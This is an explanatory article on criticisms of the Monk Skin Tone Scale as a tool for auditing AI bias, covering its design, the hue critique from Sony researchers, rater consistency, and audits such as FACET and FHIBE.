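# Criticisms of the Monk Skin Tone Scale as a Test for AI Bias

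## What is the Monk scale, and how is it used to test AI for bias?

The Monk Skin Tone scale, or Monk scale, is a palette of ten colors, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), for recording a person's skin tone. Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, created it in 2019, and Google released it in May 2022. AI researchers mostly use it for bias audits. They sort the people in a set of images by skin tone, then check whether a system such as a face detector makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. They can also count how many people of each skin tone appear in a dataset or in the output of an image generator.

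### The Fitzpatrick scale and its faults

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to Balestri (2026) in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but got darker-skinned women wrong more than 30% of the time. After the audit was published, the vendors updated their systems and closed much of the gap.

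Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types from dermatology, to separate lighter from darker faces. According to *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color*, Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale in the 1970s to help doctors choose a dose of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis. It sorts people by how their skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. It contains no colors. Fitzpatrick started with four types for white patients, and types V and VI, for brown and black skin, came later.

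So the Fitzpatrick scale measures the wrong thing for an audit, and computer vision researchers also did not use it as Fitzpatrick intended. They had people look at photographs and guess a type from skin color. John Howard and colleagues at the Maryland Test Facility, which tests biometric systems, objected to this in 2020, in slides that Monk reproduces in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*.

The Fitzpatrick scale also has too few categories for dark skin. Monk cites a 2010 study by Pichon and colleagues, who concluded that it "excludes the majority of Blacks" and puts too many Black people in type IV. If an audit groups medium brown and very dark skin in one category, a system's good results on the former can raise the average and hide its failures on the latter.

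### How Monk designed the ten colors

Monk came to the problem by studying colorism, the unequal treatment of people by the shade of their skin, which happens within racial groups as well as between them. In slides for the National Academies, he describes the socioeconomic inequality between lighter- and darker-skinned African Americans as comparable to that between African Americans and white Americans as a whole. In his slides on medical devices, the schooling gap among people aged 25 to 44 is 10.2 months between Black and white Americans and 15.4 months between light- and dark-skinned people. An audit that compares only racial groups could therefore miss much of the unfairness.

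Monk's wife urged him to make a better scale in 2019, when she was pregnant and the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have, according to Harvard's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). He drew on fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin tone to choose the colors.

How he got from there to ten exact color values is less clear. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, write that the method is not publicly known. Cheng (2024), in *Monastic Color Reproduction*, found it unclear whether Monk had measured anyone's skin with an instrument. Cheng's calculations also show that the steps between levels are very uneven. Levels 5 and 6 differ by 23.4 units on a standard measure of color difference,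 and level 3 is slightly lighter than level 2. Levels 1 and 2 differ by only 2.7 units, less than the average of 3.5 units that Cook and colleagues measured between the left and right sides of the same person's face. This probably matters little for audits, which mostly look for failures at the dark end of the scale.

The scale comes in two formats. Flat swatches give one exact color per level, for researchers who need numerical values. Shaded spheres, which Google calls orbs, look more like real skin under light, and Google intends them for raters, the people who assign a skin tone to themselves or to someone in an image. But the shading gives each orb many colors. Cheng counted 1,075 in the level 1 orb alone, and some of them would match the level 6 swatch.

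The scale's ten levels are a compromise between detail and consistent use. In *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*, Simon (2026) quotes Monk as calling ten "pretty much the breaking point" for consistent use. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, which Monk co-wrote, that older charts with as many as 36 shades overload raters and may make them agree less.

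Monk created the scale in 2019, and a US survey on health and aging began using it in 2021. The scale was released publicly in May 2022, when Google announced that it would use it in image search and photo filters and to evaluate its own face detection models. The white paper researchers usually cite is from 2023. Simon writes that Google adopted the scale in 2020, but that date can't refer to the public release.

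### Do people see themselves on it?

The main evidence that the Monk scale improves on the Fitzpatrick scale comes from a survey. Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, asked 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: the six Fitzpatrick types, the ten Monk colors, and a 40-shade palette from the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. People found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than either of the others, especially women, people of color and people with darker skin. The researchers found no statistically meaningful difference between the Monk and Fenty palettes.

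That last result matters most to auditors, because nobody can reliably sort photographs into 40 shades. If ten colors represent people about as well, the shorter scale is the obvious choice.

But the survey doesn't show that the Monk scale is a better instrument, because respondents judged whether a scale represented them. Raters may still label the same person differently, even with a scale on which everyone can find themselves. All the respondents lived in the United States, and three of the survey's five authors worked at Google.

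### An audit, step by step

Meta's FACET dataset is a good example of how the scale works in practice. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, built it to test computer vision systems. It holds 32,000 photographs showing about 50,000 people. The audit goes roughly like this:

1. **Label the people.** Trained raters draw a box around each person. Three raters then judge that person's skin tone, and each picks at least two neighboring Monk levels, because lighting makes a single value hard to defend. A rater who can't tell may say so. The dataset records how often the raters chose each level. They came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan.
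2. **Run the system.** Gustafson and colleagues gave the photographs to Faster R-CNN, a standard program that finds people in images and draws its own boxes around them.
3. **Compare the groups.** For each Monk level they computed recall, the share of people the program found. The disparity is the recall for one group minus the recall for another.

The result depends on what counts as finding someone. The usual test divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. With a threshold of 0.5, the program found 98.4% of people at level 1 and 96.5% at level 10. With a stricter threshold of 0.75, it found 85.0% and 80.4%, a gap of 4.6 points. So the program rarely missed dark-skinned people altogether, but it located them less precisely than light-skinned people.

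Gustafson and colleagues also split the results by hair type, comparing levels 1 to 3 with levels 8 to 10. At the strict threshold, recall among people with dreadlocks was 94.8% for the lighter group and 85.7% for the darker one. Among people with straight hair, recall was slightly higher for the darker group, at 85.6% against 84.8%, so skin tone alone doesn't explain the overall gap.

The labels have limits too. Skin tone is marked as unknown for 37% of the people. Level 4 is among the labels for 54%, and level 10 for only 3%. The shares for the ten levels add up to 272%, so one person often counts toward several levels, and neighboring groups contain many of the same people. I would give more weight to differences between the two ends of the scale than to small differences in the middle.

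Smaller audits can have few or no people at some Monk levels. *Envisage* (2026), which describes a system that shows patients the likely result of a nose operation, reports test results for 65 cases, split by Monk level. Five of the ten levels had no cases. A face-matching score was lower at level 7 than at levels 5 and 6 (0.793 against 0.876), but level 7 had only four cases, so the paper rightly draws no firm conclusion.

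Image generators need a different kind of audit because there is no right answer to compare their output with, so the auditor looks at whom they depict. Balestri gave two commercial generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI, neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and collected 3,200 images. Software estimated skin tone from the pixels, without human raters, and converted it to the Monk scale and two others. The software classed the people in more than 96% of the images from both systems as white. *GLEaN* (2026) reports Monk levels of 5 for prompts containing "doctor", 6 for "judge", and 9 for both "convict" and "deportee".

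### How common is the Monk scale now?

The Monk scale is well established but has not replaced the older Fitzpatrick scale. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduces a large set of photographs labeled across all ten Monk levels, describes growing adoption of the scale in recent work. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) still treats the Fitzpatrick scale as a common standard in AI fairness research and the Monk scale as the newer alternative. These are researchers' impressions rather than counts, so exactly how widely each scale is used is uncertain. Some auditors use automated measurement instead of human raters, an approach that *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) adopts after discussing both scales.

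The scale is also used in medicine. Simon reports that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2025, which Monk co-wrote, named it for testing pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen.

### Measuring skin color in numbers

Much of the criticism of the Monk scale relies on color measurements, particularly in CIELAB, a standard color space that describes any color with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). For skin, a* and b* are normally both positive.

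Researchers combine these numbers in two common ways. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, give both formulas, with the results in degrees:

Hue angle = arctan(b* / a*)

Individual typology angle (ITA) = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Hue, often called undertone, is where a skin color lies between red and yellow. A higher hue angle means yellower skin. A higher ITA means lighter skin, and researchers often use 28° as the border between light and dark. The ITA leaves out a*, the red component, because its inventors designed it to study tanning in white people. They acknowledged that other populations would need a* too.

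Cheng lists the CIELAB values of the Monk colors, so the formulas are easy to try. The last row below shows a made-up color with the lightness and yellowness of level 5 and the redness of level 7.

| Color | L* | a* | b* | Hue angle | ITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk level 5 | 77.9 | 3.5 | 23.1 | 81.4° | 50.4° |
| Monk level 7 | 42.5 | 12.3 | 20.5 | 59.0° | −20.1° |
| Made-up color | 77.9 | 12.3 | 23.1 | 62.0° | 50.4° |

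The made-up color is much redder than level 5, by about 19 degrees of hue, but has the same ITA. The Monk colors differ in hue, as the first two rows show, but each level pairs one lightness with one hue, so the scale has no separate place for someone as light as level 5 and as red as level 7.

The source of skin color data also matters. Measured skin color is the color of the skin itself. Cook and colleagues measured it by holding a colorimeter, a calibrated device with its own light source, against the skin of the hand and face. Apparent skin color is the color of the skin in an image, including the effects of light and camera. Thong and colleagues argue that apparent color is the right one for auditing computer vision, since a model receives only the image. A Monk rating from a photograph is a rater's judgment, and raters may try to allow for bad lighting, so it is strictly neither measured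 nor apparent color.

Critics of the Monk scale make three main objections. First, a scale that runs only from light to dark can hide bias linked to hue, as Thong and colleagues at Sony AI argue about such scales in general. Second, two raters may give the same person different levels. Third, the same person may get different levels in different photographs because lighting and cameras change apparent skin color.

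## Does a single light-to-dark scale miss bias linked to hue?

Thong and colleagues argue that a single light-to-dark scale misses bias linked to hue because it groups people of similar lightness together even if their skin differs in hue. If a system works well for people in the group with redder skin and badly for those with yellower skin, the group's average can still look normal.

Suppose an auditor tests a face recognition program on 1,000 people at each Monk level. At level 5, half of the people have redder skin and half have yellower skin. The program fails on 4% of the redder half and 12% of the yellower half, so its overall failure rate at level 5 is 8%. If it also fails on 8% of people at every other level, the auditor finds no gap between levels, even though the program fails three times as often on yellower people at level 5 as on redder ones.

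Groups of unequal size can mislead the auditor further. If 80% of the people at level 5 had redder skin, the error rate for the whole level would drop to 5.6%, and the program would appear to work best for level 5.

### Which scale is the criticism aimed at?

Thong and colleagues mainly criticize the Fitzpatrick scale. They mention the Monk scale in one sentence, as an alternative meant to reflect a wider range of communities, and none of their experiments uses it. They divide people into light and dark at a single point, so their results show what a two-way split misses. The Monk scale's ten levels might miss less, but finer steps of lightness still can't separate people with equally light skin of different hues.

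Alice Xiang, who leads AI ethics at Sony, made the argument to a wider public in *Rihanna’s ‘Fenty effect’ could teach AI developers about inclusivity and fighting bias* (2024), which compares audits to shopping for makeup. Xiang has a light-medium skin tone with yellow undertones, and for years could find only foundations that were too light and too pink. Xiang names the Fitzpatrick scale but not the Monk scale. But when Thong and colleagues announced their paper, they proposed their two-part measure as a replacement for one-dimensional scales in general, and Quartz, a business news site, applied the criticism to the Monk scale by name.

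Xiang worries about East Asians, South Asians, Hispanic people, Middle Eastern people and others who don't fit neatly between "white" and "black". Thong and colleagues examined skin lightness and hue in the Chicago Face Database and its Indian extension, which contain studio portraits of people who reported their own ethnicity. Lightness alone separated the Black and white subjects. White and Latino subjects had much the same lightness but a wider spread of hues, and most Asian subjects fell on the yellow side. A team that checked only lightness could therefore cover the whole range with just white and Black people and conclude that its dataset was diverse.

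### How do you measure hue in a photograph?

The Sony method needs no human raters. Software marks which pixels are skin, converts them to CIELAB, and computes the lightness (L*) and hue angle of each one. It then sorts the pixels into five clusters and discards the two darkest, which are often shadow or facial hair. It averages the most common values from the remaining clusters, giving larger clusters more weight, to get one L* value and one hue angle per face. Thong and colleagues count a face as light if L* is above 60 and as yellow if the hue angle is above 55°. They use L* instead of the ITA because the ITA and the hue angle are both calculated from b*, so the two would overlap.

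"Beyond Skin Tone: A Multidimensional Measure of Apparent Skin Color" tests whether lighting affects its scores by using a neural network to change the direction and strength of the light in a portrait. It reports that L*, the measure of lightness, changed by up to 6 points while the hue angle stayed stable. The eight hue angles it prints are all between 57° and 59°, but the L* values range from 59.4 to 71.3, so new lighting alone could move a person from the light group to the dark one.

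This is an advantage for hue, but the test covered only the direction and strength of the light, not its color. Thong and colleagues show a face under a strong color cast with a hue angle of −25°, which is outside the range between red and yellow. Makeup and flushed cheeks also produced angles below zero. In another of their examples, raising a picture's contrast lowered its hue angle from 56° to 14°. A "red" face in an ordinary photograph may therefore belong to a person with red undertones or to someone who was standing in warm light.

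### What did the tests find?

Thong and colleagues began with two widely used collections of face photographs, CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 images) and FFHQ (70,000 images).

| Apparent skin color | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light and yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark and red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Red-hued faces make up 66% of CelebAMask-HQ and 82% of FFHQ. About 80% of the light faces in FFHQ are red-hued, the same mix as in the second invented example above, so the overall result for light faces in a real dataset can hide poor results for the yellower ones. Two image generators trained on FFHQ reproduced the imbalance, with 82% and 83% red-hued faces.

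It is harder to tell whether yellow skin is *under*-represented, because that depends on how common it is among people, which Thong and colleagues don't report. The 55° cutoff between red and yellow isn't a natural midpoint either, because the skin that Cook and colleagues measured had hue angles from about 20° to 65°, and most of that range counts as red.

The next test is more informative. Twitter had a program that cropped large pictures to fit a small space. Thong and colleagues placed two studio portraits in one image, recorded which face the program kept, and repeated this for 22,500 pairs drawn from 739 people. They then gave each face an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, with each pair as a match. If two faces have ratings R1 and R2, then:

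Probability that the program keeps face 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1) / 400))

The average ratings implied that the program would keep a light face over a dark one 60.7% of the time and a red-hued face over a yellow-hued one 58.3% of the time, where equal ratings would give 50%. The gap by hue was therefore nearly as large as the gap by skin tone. The hue gap also appeared among light faces and dark faces separately, so lightness alone doesn't explain it. Other features might, since hue varied with ethnicity in these portraits, and the program may have responded to hair or face shape.

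To isolate the effect of skin color, Thong and colleagues used an image generator to rebuild all 30,000 CelebAMask-HQ faces and then produced lighter, darker, redder and yellower versions of each. They gave these to commercial programs that guess whether a person is smiling. The table shows how often Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Rekognition were right about people who were *not* smiling.

| Program | Rebuilt face | Lighter | Darker | Redder | Yellower |
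|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 80.8% | 76.4% | 86.1% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Rekognition | 93.7% | 91.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% | 96.7% |

Azure did 11 points worse when the skin was made redder, because it classed many more unsmiling people as smiling. For both programs, the difference between the redder and yellower versions was larger than the difference between the lighter and darker ones. The edits may not be equally strong, so this doesn't prove that hue matters more than skin tone. But an auditor who looked only at skin tone would have missed a large effect.

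The result depends on the quality of the edits, and Thong and colleagues acknowledge that their software sometimes changed other things, such as the background or the person's gaze. They compared each edited face with an unedited rebuilt version instead of the original photograph, which removes errors from the rebuilding but not from the edit. If smiling people tend to look redder in the software's training pictures, for instance because of makeup or flushed cheeks, making a face redder might also have made it look slightly more like a smiling one. In that case, part of the 11 points would come from the edit and not from any bias in Azure.

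Hue made little difference when the programs guessed gender. Azure's overall accuracy was 98.4% on the redder faces and 98.2% on the yellower ones. Lightness mattered more, and a light-to-dark scale would have caught its effect. Rekognition's accuracy on men was 94.8% for those with darker skin and 90.7% for those with lighter skin, because it mistook more lighter-skinned men for women.

The weakest evidence comes from face verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Thong and colleagues tested three programs, and all three did slightly better on red-hued faces:

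- **ArcFace:** 95.4% for red and 95.1% for yellow.
- **FaceNet:** 94.9% for red and 93.8% for yellow.
- **Dlib:** 94.7% for red and 93.6% for yellow.

These gaps are about one point or less, and the test had only 1,000 pairs of photographs. If half of the pairs were red and half yellow, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so a gap would have to reach nearly 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. The agreement among the three programs adds little evidence, since all three were tested on the same pairs.

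In the finer breakdown, ArcFace's best and worst scores were both on dark faces, at 96.8% for dark-yellow and 92.6% for dark-red. But the dark-yellow group was small. The three programs' scores on it fit 120, 118 and 115 correct answers out of 124, so a handful of photographs could change the ranking.

Xiang therefore goes too far in writing that AI models were less accurate for people with yellower skin. That might be true of face verification, but the data can't establish it. In the smile test, both programs had higher overall accuracy on the yellower faces than on the redder ones (91.0% against 83.5% for Azure). The experiments support the narrower claim that hue can change what a system does, and that which group loses out depends on the task.

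### Do the Monk colors already include undertones?

In response to the criticism, Monk has said that he considered undertones and chose them along the scale. Google publishes the ten colors as hex codes, so anyone can check their hues. Cheng confirmed that the codes match the published CIELAB values, and the hue angles below are calculated from those values. The last column applies Sony's two cut-offs.

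| Monk level | L* | Hue angle | Group by Sony's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 74° | Light and yellow |
| 2 | 92.3 | 74° | Light and yellow |
| 3 | 93.1 | 89° | Light and yellow |
| 4 | 87.6 | 88° | Light and yellow |
| 5 | 77.9 | 81° | Light and yellow |
| 6 | 55.1 | 74° | Dark and yellow |
| 7 | 42.5 | 59° | Dark and yellow |
| 8 | 30.7 | 49° | Dark and red |
| 9 | 21.1 | 66° | Dark and yellow |
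| 10 | 14.6 | 67° | Dark and yellow |

Monk is right that undertones vary along the scale. Hue runs from 89° at level 3 to 49° at level 8. That answers the criticism that he ignored undertones when he picked the colors. But because each level has only one hue, an audit can still miss a gap between people with redder and yellower skin at the same level.

The table also shows that no Monk color is both light and red, although light-red faces are the largest group in both photograph collections Thong and colleagues examined. The scale's undertones are therefore a poor guide to the undertones of the people at each level. An audit can still include people with light-red skin, since raters can match them by lightness and take little notice of hue anyway.

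Hue angle is less reliable at the two ends of the scale, where the colors are close to gray and a small change in color can shift the angle a lot. If level 10 had one more unit of red (a*), its hue angle would fall by 12 degrees and it would count as red. The same change at level 5 would shift the angle by only 2 degrees. Levels 3 to 6 are much more reliably yellow.

The scale also fits measured skin worst at those middle and lighter levels. Levels 1 to 6 have hue angles of 74° or more, while the highest that Cook and colleagues measured on skin was about 65°. They also asked volunteers to pick their own Monk level and compared the chosen color with each person's skin. The average difference was below 15 units, on the color difference measure described earlier, only at levels 6, 7 and 9. That difference includes lightness as well as hue, and the volunteers saw the swatches, not the orbs.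 The fit was better for Black volunteers than for others, which is consistent with the scale's aim of correcting the neglect of dark skin.

Cheng compared the Monk colors with 3,840 skin measurements from another research group and reached a similar view, finding that the two don't align well. That dataset includes only Caucasian, Chinese, Kurdish and Thai people, so it can't show how well the scale's darkest levels match real skin.

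Monk might have good reasons for these choices. A scale for human raters doesn't have to match skin exactly, and stronger differences between colors could make it easier to use. In the abstract of his 2023 white paper, Monk calls the scale "validated" and describes who has adopted it, but doesn't explain how he chose the colors or their undertones. If he published that method, readers could tell whether the strong yellow in the light levels reflects a decision about whom to represent or an accident of design.

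### Did Sony's own benchmark measure hue?

Two years after the hue paper, Sony released FHIBE, a dataset for bias audits that Thong helped create. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented to its use. FHIBE would have been a natural place to use the two-part measure.

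The FHIBE image dataset labels skin with six colors named after the Fitzpatrick types. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists the color values, which convert to hue angles from about 55° for the darkest to 79° for the lightest. So FHIBE has the same limitation as the Monk scale, with one hue per level and no color that is both light and red. Xiang and colleagues compare how well AI systems perform across groups defined by pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone, but not by hue.

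One strength of the labels is that the people in the photographs chose their own skin tone, both as it naturally is and as it appears in each picture, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). FHIBE also marks which pixels show facial skin, and its terms let users add their own labels. An auditor could therefore calculate the hue of every face and run the test that Sony left out.

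FHIBE offers indirect evidence that a light-to-dark skin tone scale is too coarse on its own. Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups when they combined skin tone with ancestry than when they used either alone. However, ancestry covers much more than hue, including face shape and where people take their photographs. Splitting people into smaller groups also tends to produce more extreme results by chance.

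Another FHIBE result is hard to square with Xiang's public argument: people with Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups for which the systems worked best, while people with African ancestry appeared more often in the groups for which they worked worst. Given the hues in the Chicago portraits, one might expect the systems to work badly for Asian people if yellow undertones were a general disadvantage. But "Asian" covers a very wide range of skin colors, and the results varied between systems and tasks, so this counts against a simple rule that systems work worse on yellower skin, not against checking hue.

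Xiang and colleagues also show that auditors can easily attribute an accuracy gap to skin color when it has another cause. In FHIBE, systems that find people in pictures were more accurate for darker skin, whereas in Meta's FACET dataset they were more accurate for lighter skin. For Faster R-CNN, the program in the FACET audit described earlier, much of the FHIBE gap came from photographs where part of the body was hidden. Among pictures with most of the body visible, Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by skin tone. If auditors found a gap between people with redder and yellower skin in everyday photographs, they would need to check whether hidden body parts or the color of the light explained it.

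## How much does a Monk rating depend on the rater, the light and the camera?

Raters may disagree about a person's Monk level, which is a problem of consistency, or they may all agree on a level that doesn't match the person's skin, which is a problem of accuracy. Consistency is much easier to test because it takes only photographs and several raters. Pangelinan, Merino and colleagues (2024) argue in *The CHROMA-FIT Dataset* that nobody can truly verify a skin tone label without measuring the person in the photograph.

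### How closely do raters agree?

Researchers usually report consistency as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated:

Intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from rater error)

Raters can have a high intraclass correlation and still often choose different levels. For *Skin Tone in the Wild*, one annotator labeled all 3,564 people in the dataset, and two others independently labeled 1,000 of them, 100 from each Monk level. The intraclass correlation was 0.939, but the raters chose the same level only 38.8% of the time. They came within one level 88% of the time.

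The correlation is so high partly because the 1,000 people covered the whole scale evenly. With that spread, 0.939 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7 levels per rater. If the raters made equally large errors on people spread evenly over only levels 4, 5 and 6, the correlation would drop to about 0.55. A high correlation is good evidence that raters can tell light skin from dark, but not that they can tell level 5 from level 6.

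The main evidence for the Monk scale's consistency comes from Schumann and colleagues, a mostly Google team that included Monk. Their Monk Skin Tone Examples (MST-E) dataset contains 1,515 photographs and 31 videos of 19 people who together cover all ten levels. Each person posed in different lighting within four hours, so that a tan couldn't change the result. Five trained raters in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) rated every image, giving each image 25 ratings.

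Within each country, the intraclass correlation was between 0.90 and 0.96 for a well-lit picture of each person, and between 0.82 and 0.95 for a matching set in worse light. These correlations are high partly because the 19 people cover the whole scale. Schumann and colleagues repeated the exercise on 86,809 faces in Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs, and got 0.875 to 0.91. That result is more impressive because most people in Open Images have lighter skin, and less variety in skin tone tends to lower the correlation.

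Ratings made in person are also fairly stable. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, which Monk co-wrote, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues rated 57 people on more than one day, on average about 100 days apart. A person's ratings typically varied by one level. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in the skin, since instrument readings also shifted between visits.

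### Why do Google's researchers recommend ten raters?

Ratings also differed systematically between the five countries. Schumann and colleagues suggest that people in different places have different mental models of the ten levels.

The team had first seen hints of this among professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States. For one person whom Monk placed at level 6, the Indian photographers tended to choose levels 3 to 5 and the Americans levels 5 to 7. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two groups differed significantly on only three of 36 images, and chance alone would produce about two. The later test is much stronger evidence because it had many more ratings.

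Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten raters per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. Five may be enough if the lighting is good or there are several pictures of the same person. For a system that will serve a single region, they suggest considering raters from that region. Using ten raters is expensive. The team spent about $780,000 on its own crowd ratings.

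To work out how many raters an image needs, they used the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability R of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.82, the lowest value found for images in poor light, averaging three raters' scores gives 0.93 and averaging ten gives 0.98. The gain is small and costs more than three times as much, so the better reason to hire ten raters is to cover more regions. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, which partly cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every rater makes.

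### Do the ratings match the skin?

Schumann and colleagues also compared the raters' median with a correct answer for each person. Across all five countries, the median was within one level of the correct answer for 18 of the 19 people (94.7%). The average distance was 0.78 levels, in good light and bad, so the median must often have been a full level off.

The reference was Monk's own judgment of the photographs, not an instrument reading. An earlier version of the paper referred only to an unnamed expert. Reviewers who rejected that version asked what qualified this person to decide the correct answer for something the paper calls subjective. The published version names Monk and cites his research on skin tone.

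Schumann and colleagues had a good reason to use a human reference. They wanted to capture social perception, or how a person's skin looks to other people, which is what matters in colorism. But with that reference, the 94.7% figure shows only that trained raters can learn to use the scale roughly as Monk does, not that their labels match the skin.

Cook and colleagues tested that directly in the self-rating study described earlier, which was funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. They compared ratings on three scales with colorimeter readings from about 1,750 volunteers. The scales were Fitzpatrick, Monk and the researchers' own Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, which has ten colors evenly spaced in lightness and derived from 2,517 earlier measurements of faces. The table shows how much skin had to differ, other things being equal, to move a rating by one step.

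| Scale | Lightness (L*) per step | Hue per step | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 14.7 units | 52° | 30% |
| Monk | 7.4 units | 32° | 57% |
| Colorimetric | 4.9 units | 35° | 61% |

The last column covers skin color and every other factor that improved the prediction, such as race. The Monk scale did much better than the Fitzpatrick scale and slightly worse than the new one. None of the three scales captured much about hue. The volunteers' hues spanned about 45 degrees, so the difference between the reddest and the yellowest skin changed a Monk rating by little more than one level. This supports the argument that auditors need to measure hue separately.

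Many of the Monk colors differ from real skin in lightness as well as hue. The volunteers' skin ranged in lightness (L*) from about 30 to 70, and only Monk levels 6, 7 and 8 lie within that range. Raters must therefore be using the scale at least partly as a ranking from lightest to darkest, rather than simply matching colors. A ranking works as long as everybody ranks people the same way.

Volunteers rated themselves 0.7 levels lighter when the scale was shown on a white background than on a gray one, as one would expect if the colors looked darker against white. Ratings also differed by 0.4 levels between the two test sites. Cheng tested four combinations of printer and paper and found that printing an accurate chart requires a combination that can reproduce a wide range of colors, especially for the lightest and darkest levels.

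Monk ratings can be consistent but imprecise. For *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues had a trained investigator rate 517 adults in Dutch dermatology clinics, who then rated themselves. Agreement was excellent on the Monk scale, at 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect, against 0.76 for the Fitzpatrick scale. The Monk ratings also followed measured pigmentation more closely than the Fitzpatrick ratings did. But when the researchers grouped the Monk levels as the FDA does, 67% of the middle group (levels 5 to 7) overlapped with the light group in measured pigmentation, and 63% overlapped with the dark group.

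Instruments can also give consistent readings that are wrong. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device gave nearly the same reading on repeated measurements, but one put people's ITA about 36 degrees lower than the other on average. The lower-reading device classed one person who reported very light skin as dark. Cook and colleagues used a different device and checked that its readings agreed with earlier published ones. Still, calibration matters more for their claim that the light Monk colors miss real skin than for their comparisons between volunteers.

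### Does a person's race change the rating?

In the self-rating study, White volunteers placed themselves 1.2 Monk levels lighter than Black volunteers whose skin measured equally light on the colorimeter. Cook and colleagues found a larger effect when people rated others.

In this second study, 1,523 raters each looked at one photograph of each of eight people, four Black and four White. Half of the raters used the Monk scale and half the Colorimetric scale. At equal measured lightness, raters placed the White subjects 2.1 Monk levels lighter than the Black ones. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. The average rating was below level 5 for every photograph of a White subject and above it for every photograph of a Black subject, even though the lightest Black subjects had skin about as light as some of the White subjects'. The lightness of the faces in the photographs didn't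 explain the split.

Psychologists had already found similar effects. *The "face race lightness illusion"* (Laeng, Kiambarua and colleagues, 2018) reports that most respondents, whatever their ethnicity, saw an African face as darker than a European face with the same average brightness.

It is less clear that knowing a person's race causes this. *Contextual Effects in Face Lightness Perception Are Not Expertise-Dependent* describes an experiment by Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who blurred the faces so that viewers supposedly couldn't tell their race. Viewers still judged the Black face to be darker, so the cause may be the pattern of light and shade in the image. But blurring can preserve differences in contrast that come from the shape of the face, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause. The cause is secondary for an auditor, because either way the rating depends on something other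 than skin tone.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Many raters judged only eight faces, so the estimate is precise for those faces but may not hold for Black and White people in general. The researchers picked subjects at the light and dark extremes of each race, which left very few faces to compare at equal lightness. They didn't calibrate the tablets, and they again showed raters the flat swatches instead of the orbs.

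Cook and colleagues also compared the Monk scale with their own Colorimetric scale, which they had built from their laboratory's measurements. They judged both scales by how well they matched similar measurements, a test that favored their own. This matters more for their claim that the new scale is better than for the race effect, which also appeared on their scale, at 2.2 levels. The self-ratings of some 1,750 people point in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, though it may be smaller than two levels for most faces.

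### Can raters see past the light and the camera?

Raters handled differences between cameras much better. Cook and colleagues used photographs of each person from three devices, and faces from one looked about 23 L* units darker than faces from another. If raters had judged only by how light the faces looked in the photographs, their Monk ratings would have shifted by about 2.7 levels. They shifted by only 0.6, the equivalent of about 5 units of real skin lightness (nearly 6 for the Colorimetric scale). People apparently notice when a picture is too dark or too bright and correct for most of the difference.

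Simple software often picks the wrong Monk color. Schumann and colleagues tried a method from earlier research that finds the skin in a photograph, averages its pixels and picks the nearest Monk color. The software included parts of the background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. Even when the researchers marked a patch of bare skin by hand, the nearest Monk color was often wrong. More careful software also has trouble, as the relighting test of Sony's method showed.

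This affects audits of image generators when they estimate Monk levels from pixels. One such audit, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, acknowledges that lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one level.

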